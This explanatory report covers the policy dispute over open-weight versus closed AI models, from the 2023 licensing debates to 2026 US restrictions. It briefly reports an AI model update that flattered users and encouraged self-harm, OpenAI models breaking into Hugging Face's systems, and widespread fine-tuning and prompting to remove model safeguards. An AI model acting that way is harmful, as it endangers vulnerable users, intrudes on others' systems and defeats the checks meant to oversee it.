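# How open-source AI communities respond to government restrictions on closed models, and the argument that central control concentrates risk

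## Open and closed models, and the two arguments in dispute

A closed AI model stays on its owner's computers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and modify. Since at least 2023, developers, researchers and governments have disagreed about whether companies should publish these files for frontier models, the most capable of the day.

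In 2026 the US government began restricting closed models as well. The best-known measure, an order of June 12, barred foreign nationals from using the newest models of the AI company Anthropic without a licence. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time and, according to Simple Model's *Turning Off AI Has Consequences*, turned the models off for everyone.

Many people who build, host and use open-weight models drew two conclusions from measures of this kind. The displacement argument is that restricting closed models shifts use and development to models that are harder to control. The concentration argument is that leaving advanced AI with a few companies or governments creates single points of failure and abuse. Critics answer that published weights give dangerous abilities to people whom nobody can monitor, and that much of the power in AI comes from sources that open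 weights do not make more widely available.

### What weights are, and who controls them

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They set how strongly the parts of the network influence one another, and so determine what the model produces for a given input. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model without that expense, although running a large model still takes a lot of hardware.

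Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to a model. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next three, outsiders can use it through a single app, call it from other software through a programming interface, or adapt it while it stays on the owner's servers. At the fifth, they can download the weights. Some developers also release the training data and code under a licence that limits use, and a few release all of it without such limits.

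The control a developer keeps after release matters most to the dispute. A company that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit how many requests a customer sends, investigate abuse, update the model, cut a customer off or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that once someone downloads a model, the developer loses all of them over that copy. The person who downloaded it can alter the model, compress it to run on cheaper machines, connect it to other software and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

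*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users came to download more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it and offered a corrected one, but it could not have replaced the copies already on other people's machines.

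Safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, depend on the same difference. Some sit outside the model, such as filters that check requests and answers, and a person with the weights can run the model without them. Others come from training the model to refuse. Removing these takes more work, but it can be done by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers also fine-tune models for ordinary uses such as minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small changes that standard tests often missed.

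Control over closed models is also incomplete. Users find prompts that get past the safeguards, and thieves could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Websites that distribute open models can delete a dangerous one, which deters casual users but does little to stop determined ones. Many people who use open-weight models never download them. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, counts dozens of companies that run these models for customers, generally at less than a tenth of the frontier price per unit of text. These hosts can keep logs and refuse service much as OpenAI can, but their customers can take the same model to another host or run it themselves.

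People often call all downloadable models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. In software, the term means that anyone may inspect, change and redistribute the source code under a standard licence. Most AI developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Some also attach conditions, as Meta did when its licence for the Llama models ruled out military use. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway. The weights matter most for misuse, because they are enough to repurpose a model whatever the licence allows.

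In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer who can send enough questions to a closed model can transfer some of its ability to an open-weight model without seeing the closed model's weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote for the company in July 2026 that industrial-scale distillation could bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. Many supporters of open weights regard distillation as a normal way to build on earlier work and object only to unlawful forms of it.

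### Who the open-source AI communities are

Developers of open-weight models include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France and Reflection in the United States. They give away the weights and earn money in other ways. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists adapting models for particular customers, hosting them, and selling agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Publishing weights can also help a smaller company reach users it could not reach by selling access alone. The companies have quite different goals. Among the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found a small one that seemed built mainly to be cheap and efficient, one from a company pursuing human-level AI, and one from a company whose stated mission was to open the most advanced models to all.

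Developers' commitment to openness can change. Meta once described open source as a way to "control our own destiny" but later cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*.

Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share models. It benefits from a large supply of models from many sources, which brings people to the site. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported that it had more than 18 million users and 3 million models when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Huang, who heads Nvidia, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and every make of chip. In October the US Justice Department was looking into whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan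 (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Many smaller toolmakers around the site write software to run, compress and adapt models, and they need access to model weights.

Open models let researchers look inside a model and change it, which a programming interface seldom allows. DeepSeek's R1, for example, allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Independent programmers who write about AI tend to value control over their own tools. Armin Ronacher, an open-source developer, granted that some of Anthropic's restrictions may be defensible, but saw a financial motive behind them. He objected that the company trained on public works and then blocked open-source developers from distilling the result.

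Hobbyists run models at home for privacy, for independence or because they enjoy it. It is hard to say how many do. Running a large model at home is still expensive. One enthusiast in the Hacker News thread *Dependents of an AI-megacorp for our "facts"?* estimated in June 2026 that equipment costing $5,000 to $10,000 could usefully run an open-weight model with a trillion weights.

Some large companies that sell something other than models also defend open weights. The first signatories of a July 2026 industry letter defending them included chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, security companies and venture funds (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). Nvidia has a fairly clear interest in open weights, because thousands of organisations running their own models would all need chips. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calls open weights Nvidia's "structural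 defense against its own cloud customers", the few very large buyers that might otherwise control who gets to run AI.

These groups all prefer downloadable models but disagree about much else. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison described the industry letter sympathetically but found its support for distillation surprising. Artzi, writing as a Cornell professor while also employed at Google DeepMind, criticised Hugging Face itself in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Hugging Face had proposed a $100 million settlement after OpenAI models broke into its systems in July, and the proposal looked to Artzi like a gift to its own platform. The camps also overlap. OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models, eventually signed the industry letter. Amodei did not sign, but he called open-weight models without dangerous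 capabilities "a public good".

### The displacement argument, link by link

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models "displaces the security problem to less visible and less governable spaces". The displacement argument discussed here applies the same reasoning to restrictions on closed models. It has four steps, and each could be wrong even if the others are right.

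1. Users move. People who lose a closed model, or fear losing it, switch to an open-weight one. They might instead pick another closed provider, wait for access to return or do without, so a good deal depends on whether an open-weight model can do the work and what switching costs.
2. Developers release more open-weight models. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and educator, argued in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that countries cut off from frontier models would invest in open alternatives. Distillation complicates this. A closed model that outsiders cannot query is also one from which they cannot learn, so a restriction could raise demand for open-weight models and slow their improvement at the same time.
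3. The destination is less controllable. This is plainly true of a model on the user's own hardware. It is less clear for someone who moves to a hosted copy, where the answer depends on what the host monitors and which country's law applies to it.
4. Total harm rises. It is not enough that some harmful use continues elsewhere; the increase there has to outweigh whatever harm the restriction prevents.

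The last link is demanding. Suppose a restriction takes a closed model away from 100 people, and 40 of them turn to an open-weight model. If nothing else changes, total harm rises only if those 40 now do, on average, more than two and a half times as much harm each as the original 100 did. The average may mislead, though, because a few people could account for most of the harm, and they may be the most eager to switch. New open-weight models also reach people who never used the closed one. Judging that effect requires an estimate of each release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A full count would also include the effects on defenders, such as security teams that lose a model they relied on.

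Someone who thinks open-weight models do more good than harm can accept part of this argument without accepting all of it. They can agree that users move to open models and that developers release more of them, and welcome both changes.

### The concentration argument, link by link

The concentration argument is about an ongoing condition, reliance on a few closed models, so it applies even when no particular restriction has prompted it. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July industry letter, makes the argument most plainly. It says that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that this reliance creates "a small number of single points of failure". The argument covers three separate claims.

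The narrowest concern is dependence on one supplier. A business that builds on a closed model has a problem if the owner raises its price, changes it or withdraws it. Switching can also be awkward, because many current models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not show it to developers in raw form. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* explains that a developer who switches providers mid-task can carry over the visible conclusions but has to reconstruct the rest. Those who can run downloaded weights can escape this dependence. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) warns countries that treat open weights as insurance that a government might also restrict which open-weight models its firms and allies may use. It advises them to keep lawfully obtained copies and the capacity to run them, and not to count on a download site staying available.

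Market power is a broader concern, since a customer could have four suppliers and still face high prices and similar terms at each. Brookings warns that a small group of closed providers might also shape regulation to keep out newcomers. Open-weight models could limit this power by giving buyers a cheaper alternative. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence that users in one marketplace shifted between open and closed models as their relative price and capability changed, which suggests that the two compete. However, a writer in Tech Policy Press argues that power is moving to the harness, the software around a model that determines what the model can access, remember and do, and that the big laboratories are taking control of it. If so, competition between models might do less to spread power, because a customer could own the weights and still depend on someone else's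 harness.

The remaining claim is that whoever controls access to a model has leverage because they can refuse it. According to Ng, both the US government and Anthropic showed this power within two weeks in June 2026. The two cases call for different remedies, because courts and elections can restrain a democratic government, while a company's leaders answer mainly to its owners and the law. Published weights weaken both kinds of leverage over models that people already hold, but do much less about future models, which developers may keep closed, or the chips needed to run them. Open weights would do nothing about the form of concentration that most worries Amodei, in which an authoritarian government trains a more powerful model in secret and gives it only to its army and security services.

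The two arguments conflict over the fact that nobody can recall an open-weight model, which is the problem with such models under the displacement argument and their value under the concentration argument. A person can hold both views, for instance by treating irreversible release as dangerous for a few capabilities and useful for everything else. Amodei's position is close to this, and he wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to establish which ones are dangerous. Many signatories of the industry letter would draw the boundary elsewhere, or would not trust a government to draw it.

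## 2023 and 2024: proposed limits on open models and the first defence of openness

People made both arguments well before the US government restricted any closed model. The rules under discussion in 2023 would have limited open models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most capable models and a regulator that might license companies to deploy them and possibly to develop them. The European Parliament wanted requirements for foundation models, the usual term then for large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks.

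Companies that sell access to closed models could have met such standards at some expense. Meeting them would have been much harder for companies that publish weights, because they could test the models they released but could not guarantee how those models would behave after other people retrained them.

### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher known for his training software and free courses, was an early critic of these proposals. In May 2023, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Two months later, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard developed the idea into a detailed attack on licensing.

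Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen: nobody can guarantee it will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee therefore has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT. The people inside the company still have the whole model, which can do far more than the service, so if AI becomes extremely powerful, they do too. The rule would mostly keep the best models from people who obey it, because anyone outside that group who wants money or power would then have a strong reason to get full access by training a model (for about $100 million, by his estimate), stealing the weights, or taking a job at a company or agency that controls them.

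Howard argues that if progress in AI stalls, licensing is unnecessary but society can live with it, whereas if progress continues, licensing produces the dangerous imbalance he describes. He thus accepts, for the sake of argument, the licensing advocates' premise that AI may become the most powerful technology in history.

Howard also doubts that licensing could work. Volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model, so a regulator would have to watch personal machines as well as data centres. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* similarly argues that enforcement needs ever more intrusive surveillance as training gets cheaper. Howard would instead regulate uses of AI, with liability for people who cause harm, disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and better protection for equipment such as DNA printers.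 In *Keep Open Source Free*, Andrew Ng also argued that governments should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone.

Two parts of the essay seem weak. Howard argues both that weights will leak whatever regulators do and that a few companies will monopolise them. Both could happen if leaked copies reached only the rich and the unscrupulous, but he also stresses how easily people can copy and share weights, and wider sharing would weaken the monopoly. He also assumes that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, because "most people are not Bad Guys" and many experts would work on countering threats. Cybersecurity offers some support for this assumption but does not prove it for AI, where one attacker might do damage that many defenders could not undo.

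### The Mozilla statement

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gathered a much wider group of signatories in the autumn of 2023, when President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI and the UK was hosting an international summit on AI safety. Its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* conceded that malicious people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of closed ones and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It called the belief that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that hurried regulation could concentrate power.

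The statement was signed by 1,821 people. Some had a commercial interest, including Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face. Others did not sell models, including the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and the digital affairs ministers of France and Taiwan. The signatories said they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI. Perhaps for that reason, the statement does not oppose a specific rule or specify which kinds of model should be published. Its evidence comes from past experience with other technology. The statement is better evidence of how many people distrusted a future of closed AI than of whether openness is safe.

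### The case for holding some models back

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made the fullest case that year for limiting open models. They agreed that open source had so far done much more good than harm, and did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish. They worried that models might soon help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

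Seger and colleagues mainly argue that the good record of open-source software may not carry over to AI models. When a programmer finds a flaw in published code, someone can usually write a fix and send it to users. Faults in a model take longer to find and are harder to repair, and attackers have good reason to keep a faulty version. Attackers can also fine-tune the model to add dangerous abilities. Because safeguards are so easy to remove, Seger and colleagues thought it was often better for a model to lack a worrying ability entirely. They cite the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose first version had a safety filter that users could easily disable. Its developer later removed inappropriate pictures from the training data instead.

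Seger and colleagues took the worry about concentrated power seriously but thought open weights only partly addressed it. "Democratising" AI may mean widening participation in developing, using, profiting from or governing it. Published weights help most with development, but training a frontier model still needed $10 million to $100 million of computing, and they expected that to rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion. Weights help least with governance, because they give the public hardly any say in what companies build. Publishing them can even strengthen a company's position. Outsiders improve the model for free, and the company can put their improvements into its products and hire people who already know its tools.

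Seger and colleagues proposed alternatives: releasing models in stages, giving researchers deeper access through special interfaces, and letting vetted users download the weights. They admitted that companies might favour friendly researchers, and suggested that an independent body decide who gets access. Their main disagreement with Howard is about whether to trust such a body. They see a democratic regulator as a check on the companies, provided the companies don't capture it, whereas Howard thought a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. More evidence about misuse would not resolve that disagreement, since it is partly about which institutions to trust.

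### Measuring marginal risk

Evidence could at least narrow the dispute over misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for assessing marginal risk. At least nine of the paper's 25 authors signed the Mozilla statement, so the group was hardly neutral about openness. One of the paper's own cases, the use of AI to find security flaws in software, shows how the method works.

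1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. In this case individual hackers, small groups or governments use a model to search for flaws automatically.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs to see what breaks. They also had a built-in advantage, because an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to worry about all of them.
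3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations use several layers of protection, run the same tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated this work with an open model. They also questioned how much safer a closed model would be. Its owner can monitor requests, but a request to find flaws may well come from a defender.
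5. Ask how easily defenders can respond to the new risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in this case to be low. Models have changed so much since then that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and anyone repeating the analysis would have to retest the assumptions in its last step. Using the same method, they found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Non-experts could produce such images with open models running on a phone or laptop, and there were already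 victims.

They then applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Four of these, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, gave no evidence of marginal risk. The cyberattack study, by Seger and colleagues, also lacked an account of the existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. The criticism seems less damaging to Seger and colleagues than it first appears, because their claim concerned future models, for which nobody could yet have had evidence.

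Kapoor and colleagues note that the method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. Also, if the baseline for each new model is only the last model released, each release could add a little risk and a long series of them could add a lot.

Kapoor and colleagues gave a more concrete reason for concern about concentration than the Mozilla statement had. They pointed to Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that exploited processor faults and created security problems on a huge scale because so many computers relied on the same designs. Similarly, thousands of applications built on one AI model might fail together. Open models can reduce this risk if people adapt them differently. Kapoor and colleagues added that open models would do little about concentration among the companies that make chips and supply computing power.

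### The federal consultation

In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights, and to recommend a policy. The order covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly the same as weights) and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332.

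Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged "great caution" about regulating the publication of open models. On the other side, OpenAI cited its work with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which it said would have been impossible if the weights had been public. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* reports this example and infers that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. This also bears on the displacement argument, because it suggests that attackers choose whatever works best for them and do not automatically prefer a model that nobody can monitor.

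Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, raised a strategic objection to open models for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The United States was restricting chip exports to slow China's progress in AI, while American companies were publishing models that Chinese laboratories might not have been able to train themselves. As a compromise, Withers suggested that the government encourage the spread of models near or slightly ahead of Chinese ones and discourage the spread of the most advanced models. He also thought open models might fall further behind closed ones as training costs passed $1 billion and companies became more secretive about their methods and data.

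In July 2024 NTIA published its conclusions in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It adopted a strict version of the marginal-risk test, under which a risk counted only if open weights increased it more than closed weights did, these models increased it more than other technology did, and future releases would add to what people could already do with published models. The agency warned against using this reasoning to argue that releasing an unsafe model is fine as long as equally unsafe ones exist.

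NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It said, for instance, that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than people could find on the internet. It also listed drawbacks of restricting weights, including slower safety research and a risk that investment and talent would move to more permissive countries. This last point is an early form of the displacement argument, though NTIA presented it as a possibility and did not estimate its size.

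The agency recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access if the risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits. An important measure would be the "policymaking runway", the agency's term for the time between a new ability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones. Restrictions would work best in that period.

This seems a reasonable plan with a serious practical weakness. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a developer had released the dangerous model. Watching closed models gives some warning, but only if open models trail them by long enough and the government is ready to act. NTIA said the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

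Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, made the case about dependence from a military buyer's viewpoint. The US Army had rejected a bid for a new aircraft that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bid did not fully meet its requirements for open design, which help other firms maintain the equipment. Dahlgren thought open weights could play a similar role for AI by letting several contractors compete to adapt and repair a system. He also asked whether Chinese open models would fill the gap if American ones left the market. By the summer of 2026, Chinese open-weight models were central to the dispute.

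### California's SB 1047

The most serious attempt at binding rules was a state bill, California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 to prevent catastrophic harm from very advanced models. The early bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. An April version, California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), let developers make a "positive safety determination", roughly a finding that a model had no hazardous capability.

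In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) objected to most of the bill's main duties. He thought the definition of a covered model could catch harmless open ones, and that reporting rules, fees and penalties would favour companies with large legal teams. He also objected to the duty to shut a model down, which was a particular problem for anyone who published weights. He worried about liability because the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot prevent every harmful use. He warned that the bill would create "single points of failure", a phrase that Nvidia and others used again in their July 2026 letter. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Rob Sherman of Meta told lawmakers the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

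In June, Howard added a distinction in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) between releasing a model, which means giving someone the weights, and deploying it, which means running a system that uses them. A law on deployment can hold whoever runs the system responsible, whereas a law on release makes the original developer answer for systems that other people build later. A company that never releases its weights can accept a law on release much more easily.

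Lawmakers amended the bill to address some of these objections. The safety determination was no longer in the summary of the late text. California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* instead required developers, before they began training, to write a safety and security protocol and build in a way to shut the model down fully. By the end, the shutdown requirement applied only to models that a developer directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The law firm Pillsbury noted that the bill would apply only to models costing at least $100 million to train. It also covered models whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

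These thresholds gave supporters a good answer to the claim that the bill would burden small developers. Kapoor and colleagues had estimated that Meta's Llama 2 models cost around $6 million to train, so even a well-known open family fell far below the threshold. Howard's concern was still reasonable in a narrower form. Training costs were rising quickly, and a start-up that would never meet the threshold might depend on Meta's next release. If liability led Meta to keep those weights private, the start-up would lose access to them even though the law didn't apply to it. It is hard to judge how likely that was, because the bill never took effect.

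The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Wiener complained that companies building extremely powerful technology still faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers. Newsom objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", and that it applied regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. These stated reasons had little to do with openness, though the second is close to Howard's view that governments should regulate uses. The first could justify wider rules, including rules for the small, specialised models that many open developers make. The veto removed an immediate threat to open models, but Newsom did not endorse the case for them. The US government's 2025 rule on model weights covered only closed models.

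## 2025 to spring 2026: a rule for closed weights only, and the displacement argument in full

In its last week in office, the Biden administration created an export control on model weights. The control was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that mostly concerned the advanced chips used to train AI. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, controls US exports that have both civilian and military uses. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

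### What the rule controlled

The bureau gave weights their own entry, 4E091, on its list of controlled items. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, including any used for fine-tuning. Under the rule's method of counting, training a simple network on text takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or word fragment), two to run the token through the network and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Such a network with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the bureau believed that no existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

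Sending controlled weights to any other country required a licence. The bureau would normally grant one for 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and refuse one for anywhere else. Companies headquartered in the United States or those 18 allies often did not need a licence, and could keep weights in most other countries if they took specified security measures. The control also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules.

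The 2025 rule restricted where model weights could go, but put no new limit on using a model through an app or a programming interface. The bureau wanted people around the world to benefit from the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. Few ordinary users would have lost anything even if the bureau had enforced the rule. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, by contrast, restricted who could use them.

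### The exemptions

Published weights needed no licence, however much computing was used to train them. The bureau exempted them because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for now, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks, since small research groups could study safety, small companies could build products such as translation software, and governments could examine the models for themselves. The bureau cited NTIA's 2024 report and said the government would keep watching for new risks.

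This is a little inconsistent with the bureau's case for controlling closed weights. It wanted to scrutinise every licence application because a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do. Publishing weights gives everyone that access at once. The exemption was defensible only because the best open models were weaker than the closed ones, and that might change.

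The exemption extended to models derived from published weights, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training total, whichever was higher. This limit allowed ordinary adaptation and also the removal of safeguards, which takes a tiny fraction of that computing.

The rule treated distillation from closed models more strictly than distillation from published weights. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A fairly small model distilled from a very large closed one could therefore fall under the control, while one distilled from published weights probably would not.

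A further exemption covered closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. A closed model qualified if its training had used fewer operations than a developer would need to match that open model with the most efficient published methods. The bureau reasoned that attackers would have no reason to steal weak closed weights when they could download stronger ones for free. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that this let the threshold rise as developers published better models. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, even though that is twice the original limit.

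### The incentive to publish

An American company that wanted to give controlled weights to a customer in Brazil would need a licence, which the bureau would probably refuse. If the company published the same weights, it would need no licence, and the customer could download them like anyone else. Publishing a strong model could also lift the controls on closed models of equal or lower capability, including those of the company's rivals.

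The rule thus rewarded developers for publishing weights, which cannot be recalled once released. That fits the second link of the displacement argument, in which a restriction leads developers to release more open-weight models. The bureau also accepted part of the argument when it declined to control models below the threshold. It reasoned that a control would not work because those models' weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

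In practice, the exemption probably gave companies little incentive to publish their best models. A company that did so would give away something expensive to make, and it could still sell access to a closed model almost anywhere. Publishing under a restrictive licence might not have helped, because the exemption depended partly on a model's licence terms, according to WilmerHale. The exemption mattered more to a company that already wanted to publish a model, because it removed a legal obstacle.

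On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule, so nobody found out how they would have responded. The bureau said it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). But another law firm, Miller & Chevalier (2026), reported in mid-2026 that the bureau had still not formally removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations.

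In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. Pillsbury concluded that the 2025 rule remained legally in effect. A company with closed weights above the threshold therefore had a formal duty that its regulator had promised not to enforce.

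### DeepSeek R1

A week after the rule took effect, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. DeepSeek had worked under tight US restrictions on chip exports, yet R1 rivalled leading closed models at what the company described as a fraction of the cost.

R1 was far below the rule's threshold. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with about 37 billion weights active for each one. By the bureau's formula, that comes to roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the limit, so 4E091 would not have covered R1 even if it had been an American closed model. The bureau had called training compute a reasonable proxy for what a model can do and had said it would consider better measures, and R1 suggested that the bureau would need them fairly soon.

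Supporters of open models saw R1 as a success for open development. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that it showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, not China overtaking the United States. He added that DeepSeek had built on research and software that others had published. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said within days that his company had been on the wrong side of history on open source.

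*The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes from R1 that export controls and access restrictions cannot by themselves stop highly capable models from appearing, and that open weights spread advanced abilities to people who lack the computing power to train such models. Both conclusions seem right, but R1 does not show that the chip controls had no effect, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with more chips. R1 is also weak evidence that the controls led DeepSeek to publish the weights. A company without enough chips to serve many customers has some reason to let them run the model themselves, but DeepSeek may have preferred openness anyway.

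### Gomes's predictions and policy regimes

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wrote *The Open-Weight Paradox* in April 2026. It is mainly about countries that cannot train advanced models. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the GPUs (graphics chips) used for AI. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Elsewhere, a government or company often has to either run a small downloaded model on ordinary servers or send its data to a foreign provider. Restricting open weights would leave only the foreign provider.

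Gomes predicts three likely consequences if governments severely restrict access without offering a supervised alternative:

- People use AI through informal channels, a practice known as shadow AI.
- Countries become more dependent on foreign cloud services.
- Demand moves to providers outside Western regulation.

Unlike the other predictions, the one about cloud services supports the concentration argument better than the displacement argument. A cloud provider can monitor its customers, so moving to one could make misuse easier to detect even as it gives the provider more power.

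Gomes argues that the amount of displacement depends on the policies that accompany the restriction. If users have no supervised alternative, they turn to hidden systems, offshore providers and illegal supply chains, and outsiders can see less of what they do. If governments combine the restriction with monitored cloud services and subsidised access, they can keep more use open to audit. Some people would still leave, especially those trying to avoid oversight. Under the third regime, which Gomes prefers, developers distribute weights widely and chipmakers build safeguards into the hardware that runs them.

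In the second regime, restriction looks better than the paper's title suggests. If a monitored service is cheap and good, most ordinary users may have no reason to leave. The benefit of restriction would then depend on how much of the harm comes from the people who leave anyway.

For the third regime, Gomes proposes three starting rules for new chips. The chips would have to produce a signed record of any training run above a certain size, run the most capable models only as approved copies, and check in regularly with an authority. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its abilities. Gomes admits that older chips without these controls would stay in use for years. The displacement argument also applies to this proposal, since Gomes acknowledges that excessive requirements could push people towards hardware that lacks the controls.

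It is also unclear how open the most capable models would remain under these rules. If a model can run only as an approved copy, people who download the weights cannot freely use or share them. Whoever approves the copies and handles the check-ins would gain a power over open-weight models that nobody has now. Someone who worries about concentrated control might object to this as much as to a closed model. Gomes proposes that several countries set the rules and regional bodies carry out the checks, which might reduce the danger if those bodies were independent.

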